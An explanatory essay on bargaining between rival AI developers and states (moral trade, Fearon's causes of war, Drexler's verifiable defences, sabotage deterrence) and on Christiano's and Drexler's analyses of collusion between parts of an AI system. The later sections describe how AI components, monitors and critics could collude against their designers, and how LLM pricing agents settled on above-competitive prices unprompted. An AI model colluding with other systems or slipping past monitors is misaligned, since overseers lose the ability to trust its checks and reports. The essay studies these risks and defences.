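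The philosopher Toby Ord calls an exchange "moral trade" when differences in moral views make it possible. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes two colleagues about to give $1,000 each to opposing campaigns on gun control. If both gave the money to the charity Oxfam instead, the political balance would stay about the same and both would think the world better off. The trade works even if each believes their own campaign is somewhat more effective than the other's, as long as they value Oxfam's work enough.

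In Tomasik's main example, the two sides in the AI race are deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who would remove most of them to prevent suffering. If total victory is worth 100 and the odds are even, each side expects 50 from the race. If they compromised instead, the welfarists could begin by removing the insects that matter least to the ecologists and keep the large animals that matter most, which would leave each side with about 60.

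How the parties divide such gains depends on their power. Tomasik also considers welfarists with only a 20% chance of winning, who expect 20 from the race while the ecologists expect 80. He applies a rule from the mathematician John Nash, which selects the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over what each expects from the race. On his assumed curve of possible deals, the welfarists get about 34 and the ecologists about 88. Both gain, but a group with no chance of winning starts from zero and may be left out of the bargaining.

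Rivals who want the same thing have much less to exchange. If one faction wants paperclips and the other wants staples, and both need the same metal, then neither prefers, say, a guaranteed half of the metal to a 50% chance of getting all of it. Both could gain from a staple that held paperclips inside it. Moorhouse and MacAskill call something that serves two sets of values at once a "hybrid good", but they doubt that one would often be nearly as good for either side as what that side would make alone. They point out that two people who agree that worship matters most, but worship different gods, may have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist. By the same reasoning, two governments that both want to lead the world in AI may have less to offer each other than their similar ambitions suggest.

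People are also reluctant to trade away goals they regard as sacred. Offering money for a concession on a holy site can make its defenders less willing to compromise, and Tomasik reports that people can come to treat modern issues, such as Iran's nuclear program, the same way. They are more willing to concede something sacred if the other side does too. Offering a share of AI profits might therefore do little to settle a dispute about national sovereignty, but guaranteeing the other side's sovereignty might do more.

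### When does bargaining destroy value?

Moorhouse and MacAskill's main worry about compromise is that one party can threaten to create what another most hates. In their example, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't care about them at all. Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. In an ordinary trade, Bob could refuse and be no worse off than if he had never met her. A threat lowers his disagreement point, so giving in may be his best choice even though he would much prefer a world without Alice.

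If Bob refuses and Alice carries out the threat, the damage could outweigh the benefits of a great deal of successful trade. A note to *Convergence and Compromise* supposes that 1% of all resources go into carrying out threats. If bad things count as much as equally large good things, the future loses at most two percentage points of its value. If bad things count 100 times as much, the harm from that 1% outweighs the good from the other 99%, and the future is worse than nothing.

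Threats can do harm even when nobody carries them out. People with scruples about making threats can't respond in kind, so they may lose most of what they have to people without scruples. Caring more about preventing suffering also makes someone a better target.

Alice has to convince Bob that she would carry out her threat, because mistreating the animals gains her nothing once he has refused. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent AI to make contracts that nobody can break, which would allow many trades that distrust now prevents. People could also bind themselves to carry out threats, which would make those threats more believable.

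Moorhouse and MacAskill think people should try hard to prevent value-destroying threats, even if that requires large sacrifices, but they don't have a settled method. Legal systems already punish extortion and threats of violence, but they point out that existing laws still allow some value-destroying threats. Alice might, for instance, threaten to do something on her own land that is legal but that Bob finds horrifying. Moorhouse and MacAskill take this gap in the law as a sign that it may be very hard to say objectively which threats to ban. They also aren't sure that every group would accept a law against such threats, or that the law would last. There is little public research on the subject, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

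Tobias Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2018) suggests that an agent could add a "meaningless" goal to the things it cares about. Bob, for example, might come to care as much about preventing some pointless object from existing as he does about animals. If he responded to threats just as before, Alice could threaten to make the object instead, and no animal would suffer if she did. Baumann acknowledges that Alice could still extort resources and use them to become more powerful. He considers the method more realistic for advanced AI systems than for people, who would find it hard to change their own goals like this.

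Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if someone found a way to prevent value-destroying threats, trade could bring about a nearly ideal future according to most of the moral views they consider, though not linear views. Many of the other views need few resources on a cosmic scale, so setting aside even a small fraction of all resources for them could achieve a great deal.

### Why might everyone want something that nobody pays for?

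A moral public good is something many people want for moral reasons but would each rather others paid for, such as an end to extreme poverty. The AI researcher Paul Christiano illustrates the idea in *Moral public goods* with a kingdom of a thousand nobles and a million peasants. A dollar does about 10,000 times as much good for a peasant as for a noble, but each noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about themselves. A noble therefore values the good done by giving away a dollar at only one cent.

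If a tax makes every noble pay a dollar, the peasants receive $1,000, which is worth $10 to each noble by the same arithmetic. So all the nobles would vote for the tax, although none would give voluntarily. One reader objected that the example assumes people are just charitable enough to support redistribution but not to give, whereas some people actually care far more than others. That weakens the claim that nobody would give anything, but those who do care could still achieve more if the rest had to contribute.

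Davidson and colleagues apply the idea to a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each person values filling a galaxy with copies of themselves a thousand times as much as filling it with something everyone likes, such as a flourishing civilization. Without a deal, they all make copies. If they all agree to make civilizations, each gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, and so ends up a thousand times better off. Such deals work especially well for people with linear preferences, who often gain little from swaps like stars for planets.

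Each person would do best by filling their own galaxy with copies while everybody else kept the agreement. Davidson and colleagues had hoped advanced AI would solve this problem through voluntary contracts, but found it surprisingly hard to avoid. People might even alter themselves so that they no longer valued the shared good and had no reason to pay for it. Social pressure may work only in groups of up to a few thousand people. Davidson and colleagues put most hope in governments that can tax people to pay for goods they have voted for, in a world where many people hold power.

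Coordination doesn't always help. Some people seem to spend a fixed share of their income on good causes however much each dollar achieves, so a better bargain wouldn't make them spend more. If private wants have a firm limit, a single ruler might fund more shared goods than a million coordinated owners would, since satisfying one person's wants takes less of the total wealth. A group might also agree on something terrible, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers. And a group with a shared aim gives an extortionist a single target.

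The gains grow with the number of people who take part. In a deal between two AI developers with linear preferences, each would have to value the shared good at least half as much as its private goal for switching to the shared good to make sense. Among a million people, each would have to value it only a millionth as much. Most of the gains would therefore come from including the many people whom developers and governments serve. A race that left one winner in control of everything would remove nearly all the partners needed to achieve those gains.

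## Why might rivals fight when a deal would benefit both?

Two rivals can both see a deal that would leave them better off and still fight. War, for example, kills people and destroys property, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement they reached afterwards. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked what keeps rational leaders from reaching that settlement without fighting. He was writing about states, but the same question applies to any contest that wastes part of what the rivals want, including a race to build AI.

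Fearon set aside wars caused by irrational leaders, and by leaders who enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, though he thought both causes were important. An AI company's owners could resemble the second kind of leader if they kept most of the prize while the public bore much of the risk. But Fearon showed that rivals can also fight when each acts sensibly on behalf of its whole side.

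### The deals that beat a fight

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning all of it, B has a 40% chance, and each side loses 10 either way. A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from a fight, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. If they divide the prize instead, A should accept anything above 50 and B should accept anything above 30, which leaves up to 70 for A. Both sides therefore do better than they would by fighting if A gets between 50 and 70 and B gets the rest.

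In general, if A would win with probability p and fighting would waste c_A for A and c_B for B, as fractions of the prize, this "bargaining range" runs from p − c_A to p + c_B. Its width is the total a fight would waste, which is 20 here. If A is stronger, it can demand more, but some deal still leaves both sides better off than fighting.

The range widens if the parties dislike risk, since each would give up something to avoid a gamble. A larger prize doesn't necessarily make a deal easier to find, because the cost of fighting may shrink relative to the prize. If the prize grew to 1,000 and a fight still cost each side 10, the range would run from 590 to 610, or 2% of the prize instead of 20%. Abundance does help if fighting would destroy much of the new wealth, or if the parties value extra wealth less as they get richer, and Drexler assumes both.

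### What if each side thinks it would win?

Suppose A and B are competing for a prize worth 100, and fighting would cost each of them 10. If A puts its chance of winning at 60% and B puts its own at 65%, A wants at least 50 and B wants at least 55, so no division of the prize satisfies both. In general, no deal satisfies both sides when their estimates add up to more than 100% by a margin larger than the total cost of fighting as a share of the prize.

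Neither side can simply take the other's word about its strength, because each has a reason to exaggerate to get better terms. A side that proves its strength may also lose its advantage by revealing it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought his forces had an even chance if they attacked at once. Japan knew much more about both armies. According to Fearon, its government would have compromised, but it couldn't show the Russians how it planned to win without making victory less likely.

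An AI developer that has automated much of its research may hide this so that rivals don't copy its methods, and one that has fallen behind may pretend it hasn't. To prove its lead, a developer might have to reveal the techniques that produced it. Two developers could therefore each believe they were ahead and refuse any deal that treated them as equals.

Private information can cause a fight even when both sides agree on the odds. Suppose A doesn't know whether a fight would do 10 or 35 in damage to B, and thinks the two equally likely. B would accept a demand for 70 in either case. It would accept a demand for 95 only if the damage would be 35, and otherwise the two sides would fight, which is worth 50 to A. The larger demand is therefore worth 72.5 to A on average, more than the 70 it could be sure of, so A makes it and half the time they fight. B can't prevent this by announcing that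 the damage would be only 10, because it would say the same if the damage would be 35.

### Can every prize be divided?

Some prizes seem impossible to split. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, and nobody proposed alternating between candidates. Fearon accepts that an indivisible prize could make a fight rational, but he finds this the least convincing explanation for war because rivals can usually add money or concessions on other issues to a deal. They can also draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to share out construction contracts.

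Being the first to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks) is indivisible in the same way. The winner could still divide the benefits by sharing revenue, access or votes on how to use the system. But that wouldn't satisfy a developer that wanted first place for its own sake, or one that expected the winner to take back what it had shared.

A prize can also look indivisible because giving up part of it would weaken a party in later disputes. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more. A country might have the same fear about giving up AI chips in a deal.

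### Why can't the stronger side just promise?

A commitment problem arises when a party will later have a reason to break a deal and the others know it. Suppose A and B agree today that A will get 60 and B 40, which both prefer to fighting. But tomorrow a breakthrough will raise A's chance of winning a fight from 60% to 95%.

| | Today | Tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| A's chance of winning | 60% | 95% |
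| What A expects from a fight | 50 | 85 |
| What B expects from a fight | 30 | −5 |
| Shares for A that beat fighting for both | 50 to 70 | 85 to 100 |

Tomorrow A could do better by fighting than by keeping the agreement. B would lose by fighting, so A could demand everything and B would have to give in. If B sees this coming, it will fight today for an expected 30 rather than accept almost nothing tomorrow. A then expects 50 instead of the 60 it had agreed to. Both sides know the odds and neither wants to fight, but A has no way to commit to keeping the agreement.

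A might be able to pay B in advance. In Fearon's model, the prize comes in instalments and the most A can do is give B the whole of the first one. In this example, that prevents a fight only if the first instalment is worth at least 30% of the total. When A's later demands would still leave B something, B attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning before and after the shift. B's cost of fighting, c, is measured against the prize in one period, and δ is the weight that both sides give the next period relative to this one. As δ approaches 1, the right-hand side shrinks to nothing, and almost any rise in A's strength is enough to make B attack. Drexler wants leaders to take the distant future seriously, but in this model patience makes the problem worse.

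Germany's leaders had such a fear in 1914. Russia's army was growing, and a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans without ever invading Germany. Russia might have promised restraint, but it would have had little reason to keep the promise once it was stronger. Fearon claims only that this made Germany's leaders more willing to risk war, not that it alone caused the First World War.

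In an AI race, the breakthrough might be a system that can do AI research without people. A state that expected its rival to build one first might sabotage the project while it still could. A company can't legally do that, but it might cut corners on safety now to stop its rival from getting too far ahead.

An advantage from striking first creates a related problem. Suppose A wins 75% of the time if it attacks first but only 45% of the time if B does. With the same costs of 10, A needs at least 65 not to attack, and B needs at least 45. Together they need 110, but they have only 100 to divide. A cyberattack that disabled a rival's data centers could give the attacker such an advantage. Fearon thinks first-strike advantages large enough to rule out every stable deal are rare, and that smaller ones usually make other disputes harder to settle.

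### Does abundance make promises easier to keep?

Abundance makes breaking a deal less tempting, but a side that becomes much stronger may still break it. Under Drexler's assumptions, with thousandfold growth, a grab is worth attempting only if its chance of success is above about 92%. A side with a 60% chance would keep the deal, but would break it if its chance rose to 95%.

Abundance also makes it harder for A to pay in advance, because nearly all the wealth comes after the shift in power. If their total wealth is about to grow a thousandfold, what the two parties own today is only a thousandth of what they will divide.

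On the other hand, abundance makes it easier for A to be generous. If B were sure of getting even a tenth of a thousandfold expansion and cared only about its own resources, it would rarely want to fight. But B would depend on A's goodwill, and an A strong enough to take 90% might also be able to take the rest or end B's independence. With enough abundance, B worries mainly about its safety rather than the size of its share.

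### Would highly capable AI systems avoid these traps?

More intelligent parties might find ways around these problems. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) examines when AGI systems would fail to do so and could fight each other, perhaps in a "flash war". The three wrote for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent large-scale suffering. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton calls a conflict costly when every party would prefer some other outcome. Fearon wanted to explain why conflicts like this happen.

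Capable AI systems might avoid many such conflicts if they could prove facts about themselves and bind themselves to promises. For instance, one system might let another inspect its code. But adopting tools for cooperation may be risky early on, when several powerful AI projects are competing. A developer that opened its system to inspection might expose weaknesses before its rival did the same. There may also be basic limits on computation. Checking that a very complex system will always keep a promise could take more computing power than anyone has.

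Other conflicts would remain even if disclosure and promises worked perfectly. One AI system might bind itself to accept no less than 60% of a prize, and its rival to accept no less than 55%. Both would prefer a compromise, but their commitments would prevent one. An AI system might also want conflict because it is spiteful or enjoys risk. A spiteful system counts its rival's losses as its own gains, so there may be no deal that both sides prefer to fighting.

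Clifton and colleagues argue that these conflicts could happen even between AI systems that try to do what their overseers want. Developers might settle on designs that can't solve problems of information and commitment. The systems might unintentionally distort people's preferences, or a catastrophe might leave people unable to correct a system that had misunderstood them. The researchers recommend studying how AI systems should bargain and how training might produce spite. They don't estimate how likely any of these conflicts is, and they admit that their account has few concrete examples.

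### The security dilemma

A state that tries to protect itself can make others feel less safe. Suppose it builds an AI system to find flaws in its own computer networks. The same system could find flaws in a rival's networks, so the rival builds one too, and both end up more exposed. Political scientists call this the security dilemma.

As Drexler explains in *Coercive Cooperation*, Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. The situation is most dangerous when attack has the advantage and the weapons look the same.

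According to Fearon, the security dilemma alone can't explain a war, because states could still bargain over their weapons. It becomes dangerous when it creates one of the other problems. If a state's new defences will also make it much better at attacking, its rival faces a commitment problem and may want to act before those defences are ready.

### How does Drexler hope to make rivals secure?

Drexler's main answer is for states to build defences on an enormous scale. In a note to *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, he objects that the usual question of whether a technology favours attack or defence assumes that states deploy similar amounts of each. If AI greatly expanded production, states could agree to build far more defensive systems than offensive ones and check that they had done so. Arms manufacturers might oppose this less because they would still have plenty of work.

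This plan needs AI that people can control, a huge increase in production, defences that rivals can recognize as defences, and time to develop them. In a note to *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler (2025) predicts that provably secure software will come first, followed by tools for checking on rivals, then much greater production and the ability to deploy new systems quickly. He expects verifiable defences on an overwhelming scale to come last because they depend on all the others. One side could become much stronger well before then, so Drexler proposes preparing plans early and starting with low-risk cooperation on safety standards and ways of checking compliance.

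Those checks would rely on "structured transparency", revealing only what each check needs. Drexler (2024), in *Security without dystopia*, describes tools that remove sensitive details, limit which questions an inspector can ask and how often, or use AI to search for specific threats. For example, an inspector's program might run inside a rival's data center and report only whether any training run had exceeded an agreed size. Such a tool could have helped with Japan's problem in 1904 if it had shown Russia how strong the Japanese army was without revealing its plans.

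However, the inspector has to trust the equipment, and the program can't detect a data center that the rival has kept secret. Drexler acknowledges that reliability, trust and the computing power required are hard problems. A successful check also shows only that A is keeping the deal now, not that it will keep it after a breakthrough. But if B could see a breakthrough coming and respond early, A would have fewer chances to gain a decisive lead in one step.

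Drexler's argument also depends on both sides holding back because they are unsure who would win. Experts disagree even about what current AI can do, and states don't know what their rivals have stolen. In 2023 the United States discovered that a Chinese hacking operation called Volt Typhoon had been inside critical American infrastructure for years.

Uncertainty restrains leaders only if they recognize how little they know. If two rivals would each lose the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by fighting, they have the full range of deals available when both put their chances of winning at 50%. If each puts its own chance at 65%, no deal would satisfy both. Russia knew little about Japan's army in 1904 but was confident anyway. Drexler accepts that different readings of the same uncertainty could cause dangerous mistakes, and warns that a state that believed it was losing might take extreme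 measures, perhaps even using nuclear weapons.

Transparency could therefore backfire if it made clear who was ahead. Drexler suggests that states could choose what to reveal to preserve some useful uncertainty. But they would have to agree on what to hide, and the leader might want its lead known.

In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler proposes offering a rival mutual security while pressing it to accept. He sees three obstacles to agreement: leaders don't know that mutual security is feasible, military institutions exist to win contests, and each side expects the other to exploit any concession. The state that first sees the chance for mutual security would use diplomatic leverage and point to the growing dangers of the race. If its rival understood the offer and still refused, the first state would treat the refusal as a possible sign of hostility and build up its forces further.

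For this to work, the rival has to distinguish pressure to cooperate from an attempt to dominate. Yet Drexler himself writes that, when uncertainty is this deep, seeking peace through strength becomes "indistinguishable from pursuit of offensive superiority". The rival might also refuse because it expects the other side to break the deal once that side is stronger. It would be a mistake to read this commitment problem as hostility.

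### Could the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

Drexler wants to make rivals secure, but in *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to hold back because their AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage. If one state made a bid for AI dominance, others would sabotage its project, perhaps by secretly spoiling training runs or, in an extreme case, bombing data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

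"Superintelligence Strategy" points out that governments have considered preventive attacks before, as the United States did in the early 1960s when it thought seriously about crippling China's nuclear program. To keep Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) stable, the paper recommends that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

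Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary pause because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it, and nobody could verify that everyone had stopped. They also reject a government-led American project to build superintelligence first, because satellites would spot it and China would act before it was finished.

They are less hopeful than Drexler about defence. An engineered virus could spread before anyone had a cure, and operators of power and water systems can leave known software flaws unrepaired for years. Drexler would try to stop an attack earlier, for example by having AI monitor gene synthesis everywhere so that nobody could make the virus. He recognizes that such monitoring could become oppressive. The two strategies also conflict, since strong defences around data centers would make sabotage less likely to succeed.

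In the earlier example, a credible threat of sabotage could solve B's problem. Suppose A can keep its share of 60 or try to become so strong that B must give it all 100. If successful sabotage would leave A with 40, A should keep to the deal as long as the sabotage is more than two-thirds likely to work. The threat is believable because B would otherwise lose everything. B then has no need to attack today, and A and B get 60 and 40 instead of the 50 and 30 they could expect from a fight.

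But Fearon later argued, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, that AGI is unlikely to let a country destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons or block every missile. Nobody could test such a system realistically, and the rival could use decoys or other ways to deliver its weapons. If he is right, an AI breakthrough wouldn't let one nuclear power safely invade another, so countries would have less reason to sabotage a rival's AI research. Drexler's defences also wouldn't fully protect anyone from nuclear attack.

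Karl Mueller replies in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that feared a disarming attack might strike first even if the attack was impossible. He adds that covert sabotage, which MAIM partly relies on, is hard to trace and therefore hard to deter by threatening retaliation. States might therefore use it against projects that posed no real threat. He also considers other ways to prevent attacks, including stronger protection and rewards such as shared technology.

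Sarah Kreps thinks the period before AGI is the most dangerous, when nobody knows how close a rival is. She suggests that a faster and more open race could be safer because it would shorten that period. Miles Brundage disagrees because haste already leads developers to cut corners. Openness is also risky under the threat of sabotage, since the information a state has to reveal to reassure its rivals could help them choose a target.

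Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that ordinary arms control can provide this reassurance. Military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need deep access to a country's military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to set standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that would make military AI recognizable. This would address one of Jervis's two conditions, but a country could still secretly keep unmarked military systems.

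Even if deterrence works, it mostly preserves what the parties already have. In the example, it saves the 20 that a fight would have wasted, which benefits both sides, but it doesn't make the prize larger. If A and B could create 200 by developing AI together, the threat of sabotage alone wouldn't make them cooperate, and they might sabotage the projects that would have produced the new wealth. The threat could still lead them to negotiate, since a state that can't win alone has more reason to do so. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that neither the United States nor China wants terrorists to get AI that can help them build biological weapons, a shared interest from which negotiations could start.

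## What happens when the parts of an AI system have different objectives?

Rival developers may fail to reach a deal that would benefit them both. People who design AI systems sometimes worry about the opposite problem, in which parts of one system that are supposed to check or compete with each other cooperate at the designers' expense. Researchers call this collusion.

Christiano's *On heterogeneous objectives* (2015) is about collusion between the parts of a single AI system. It doesn't discuss rival companies or states, and Christiano's reasons for optimism depend on how designers train the parts. But two parts that could both gain from a deal are in much the same position as two rivals, so some of the analysis applies to rivals too.

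The essay, a post from *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, answers a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky had said that people who don't know how to reach a goal safely with one AI shouldn't imagine they could do it with two or more. He argued that if they understood which computations give the right answer, they wouldn't need to picture those computations spread across several "imaginary people". Christiano disagreed, and thought worries about collusion were leading people to dismiss promising ways of controlling AI.

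### Why give the parts different objectives?

Designers usually train a machine-learning system by choosing an objective, a score for how well the system does, and searching for a version that scores highly. With heterogeneous objectives, they choose different scores for different parts and no explicit score for the whole. Christiano thinks that talk of "imaginary people" describes nothing more than this. Computer scientists often describe an optimization process as if it were a person with a goal, because people are good at thinking about people.

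One example is a generative adversarial network, in which one part produces samples, such as pictures of faces, and the other tries to tell them from real examples. In theory, this contest has an equilibrium in which the samples follow the same distribution as the real examples, so the second part can only guess. Real networks fall short of this, and Christiano can describe what they do only by restating the game, saying that they produce samples they can't distinguish from the training data.

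He also mentions the self-driving cars of the time, which had separate components for vision, control and route planning. Their engineers had no precise definition of good driving. They optimized each component for its own task, and their idea of good driving was implicit in those choices.

Christiano argues that designers can't optimize every part of a system for what they really want, because they can't give concrete feedback on that in a form a machine-learning system can use. People also build search engines and operating systems without being able to say exactly what the whole system optimizes. When engineers use formal methods, they usually prove that a system has particular properties, not that it serves its users as well as possible.

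Christiano's own research gave him another reason. He wanted to show how people could control AI if they first solved certain hard technical problems. Such arguments generally use the same capability several times in different ways, so they lead to systems with several optimized parts.

### The cookie game

Christiano thinks collusion is probably the most principled objection to such designs, and he illustrates it with a game. Every day, two agents each have a chance to steal a cookie. A successful theft earns the thief a reward of 1. If the other agent interferes, the theft fails, the thief gets −2 and the interfering agent gets 1.

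A designer who wants to protect the cookies might reason as follows. If B tries to steal, A gets 1 by interfering and nothing by looking away, so A will interfere. B can foresee this and won't try, since 0 is better than −2. A won't try either, for the same reason, so no cookie should ever go missing.

But if both agents do steal, these are their payoffs for the day, with A's first:

| | B looks away | B interferes |
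|---|---|---|
| **A looks away** | 1, 1 | −2, 2 |
| **A interferes** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which interfering takes the place of cutting corners. If both agents looked away, each would get 1, compared with 0 if neither stole anything. Stealing and looking away is therefore a Pareto improvement on the designer's plan for the two agents, but a complete failure for the designer.

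A conditional promise is enough to produce this outcome. Suppose each agent can commit to stopping the other's theft if and only if the other agent stops the theft it is attempting itself. Neither can then gain by interfering, because doing so would reduce its payoff from 1 to −1, so both steal and neither stops the other. Since each agent has a strong incentive to make such a promise, Christiano expects them to find a way if there is one.

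Agents that meet repeatedly don't even need to make promises. Suppose each looks away until the other interferes, and from then on stops every theft, so that stealing no longer pays. An agent that breaks this arrangement gets 2 that day and nothing afterwards, while one that keeps to it gets 1 every day. If δ is the weight an agent gives tomorrow relative to today, keeping to the arrangement is better when

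1 ÷ (1 − δ) > 2

which means that δ must be above one half. Two such agents would take 60 cookies in 30 days. Agents that cared only about today would go back to stopping each other, and so would agents that knew which day was the last, because a favor on that day could never be returned.

The designer could therefore let the agents meet only once. Even then, agents that can follow each other's reasoning might be able to make believable promises, and agents that reason alike might each conclude that the other will make the same choice. Christiano describes several such possibilities, admits that some are quite speculative, and doesn't know whether there are more.

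Blocking one route to a deal doesn't remove the agents' reason to look for another. Christiano compares this to relying on a system that wants a cookie but can't quite jump high enough to reach it. If collusion is as hard to prevent as this suggests, designers who optimize one part for X and another for Y should expect a system that pursues some combination of the two. In mathematical terms, if the parts can also agree to draw lots, every Pareto-efficient deal between them maximizes a weighted sum

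wX + (1 − w)Y

for some w between 0 and 1. The value of w would depend on how the parts bargained. The designer's own goal, which was supposed to come out of their rivalry, has no place in the sum.

### Training that gives no credit for favors

Christiano is not convinced by his own case for worry. The cookie thieves follow strategies chosen to maximize their rewards over many days, whereas a common kind of training evaluates each action separately.

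His example is stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. Suppose one part of a system uses a rule f to turn an input x into an action, and a score called the loss, ℓ(f(x), x), is lower when the action is better. In each round, the part receives an input, which may depend on its earlier actions. The algorithm computes how small changes to f would affect the loss on that same input, then makes a small change that reduces it.

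In the cookie game, the input might be that the other part is stealing. Interfering gives a lower loss than looking away, so the algorithm shifts f towards interfering. If this part had looked away, the other might have done the same the next day. But that benefit would have come through the next day's input, and the algorithm compares actions only on the inputs that came up, so it doesn't reward a part for causing a better input.

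Christiano supports this with a standard theorem. If fₜ is the rule in round t and xₜ is the input, then for any fixed alternative rule f′,

Σ ℓ(fₜ(xₜ), xₜ) ≤ Σ ℓ(f′(xₜ), xₜ) + R(T)

where both sums run over all T rounds. The total loss is at most that of any fixed alternative on the same inputs, plus a term R(T) that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. (Christiano writes "at least as large" where the theorem needs "at most".)

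Suppose the other part steals in every one of 10,000 rounds, and R(T) is the square root of T, or 100. Always interfering would have earned 10,000. By the theorem, the trained part must earn at least 9,900, so it can fail to interfere in at most 1% of rounds. Over a million rounds, that limit falls to 0.1%. Once nearly every theft fails, the same kind of training pushes the other part to stop trying to steal.

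The theorem assumes that the problem is convex, which roughly means that the loss forms a single bowl as the rule's settings vary, so going downhill always leads to the lowest point. The losses of neural networks don't have this shape. Christiano treats this as a separate difficulty and makes the large assumption that designers can optimize well anyway.

Even in the convex case, the theorem implies only that a part won't sacrifice its own score to influence the others. Something else in the system could still be shaping the part's inputs. Christiano acknowledges this, and replies that such outside influence could affect any software.

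Christiano also expects designers to watch for collusion because it would spoil their products. In a self-driving car, for example, the control system's score might depend on the vision system's reports. If the vision system started distorting its reports to raise that score, the engineers would treat it as a bug. He sees no reason to assume that unknown future training methods will introduce a flaw like this that nobody can fix.

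### Which systems does this argument leave out?

Christiano's conclusion applies to systems trained on individual actions, where longer-term aims enter only through people's judgments of those actions. If a developer instead rewards a long series of actions for its final result, training can reinforce favors that bring a benefit before the series ends, and the theorem about single rounds is much less reassuring. Christiano thought that some methods of reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, might behave differently from the method he had analyzed, though he saw no obvious extra danger in them.

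He agrees with the skeptics that designers shouldn't count on agents with conflicting long-term goals to do anything except optimize some combination of those goals, especially if the agents can influence the design of the system around them. Using such agents makes sense only if the designers' own values are part of the combination, perhaps because at least one agent shares them. Even then, it would be hard to predict how much weight those values would get.

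Training could also produce agents like this by accident, if the simplest way to do well at many tasks is to create a sophisticated planner that is willing to collude. In 2015 Christiano saw little reason to think this was true. If it was, he thought, designers would probably be unable to control the planner's goals at all, so they would have other problems besides collusion. They might, for example, end up with an AI that loves hamburgers and does its work because people give it hamburgers in return.

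These exceptions matter more now that developers deploy language models as agents that carry out long tasks and deal with other agents. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes how pricing agents built on language models can settle on prices above the competitive level in markets with few sellers, without anyone telling them to. Setting prices is much like the repeated cookie game. Each seller could gain by undercutting the other, but both earn more if neither does, and each can respond to what the other did last time. The customers are in the designer's position because they rely on the sellers' rivalry. Researchers have also begun to study agents that choose to collude, as in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026).

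The pricing results are consistent with Christiano's argument, which excludes agents that seek profit over many rounds. But they show how easily a system can fall outside that argument. A language model may have learned from its training text that price wars hurt sellers, so it could avoid undercutting a rival even if its training never rewarded such restraint in any market.

### Can designers make collusion harder?

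Designers can choose what information each part of a system has, what it keeps in memory and what it can communicate with. Christiano suggests dividing decisions among agents that each optimize only for their next payoff, which seems to rule out both promises and long-running exchanges of favors. Designers could also train parts on cases where they would otherwise collude. Other AI systems could help find those cases, but only if they don't collude too.

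He also suggests giving two parts almost exactly opposite goals, so that they have little to offer each other. Someone who relies on two AI systems to check each other should want their contest to be as close to zero-sum as possible, unlike someone who wants peace between rival developers, who hopes that their contest is far from zero-sum.

Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) gives a fuller list of conditions, adapted from one of his earlier reports. He says the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish the underlying idea around 1990.

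| Conditions that make collusion easier | Conditions that disrupt it |
|---|---|
| There are few parties | There are many parties |
| It can succeed even if some refuse | It fails if anyone refuses |
| The parties have similar histories and goals | The parties have different histories or opposed goals |
| They can communicate freely | They can communicate only through limited channels |
| They make repeated decisions that others can see | They make single decisions that others can hardly observe |
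| They all know that these conditions hold | They lack shared knowledge of their situation |

Drexler argues that the conditions on the right suit ordinary engineering. A designer who wants good answers will have several different systems propose them and several others look for mistakes, and any one of these critics could expose a deception. In Drexler's plan, people choose among the proposals with advice from competing AI systems, specialized agents carry out the work, and other systems monitor it.

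The benefit of having many critics depends on how different they are. If 20 critics each had a 90% chance of going along with a deception, and their choices were independent, the chance that all of them would go along would be about 12%. If they were copies of one model and always chose alike, it would be 90%.

Skeptics can reply that systems far more capable than their designers may find ways to cooperate that nobody thought to block. Monitoring is also risky, because a good monitor has to understand deception and how other AI systems reason. Drexler answers that he needs only one arrangement that works, so skeptics have to show that collusion would defeat every possible one. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims that collusion is inevitable. But a developer about to rely on a particular arrangement needs evidence that it works, and general arguments on either side can't provide that.

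### When is collusion the same thing as cooperation?

The cookie game can also describe two rival developers. Suppose each can start an AI project that is worth 1 if it succeeds, and each can sabotage the other's project, which earns the saboteur 1 and leaves the victim with −2. If they expect sabotage, neither starts. If they can trust each other not to sabotage, both start and both gain. A mediator would call this cooperation, although the payoffs and reasoning are the same as in the case of the cookie thieves.

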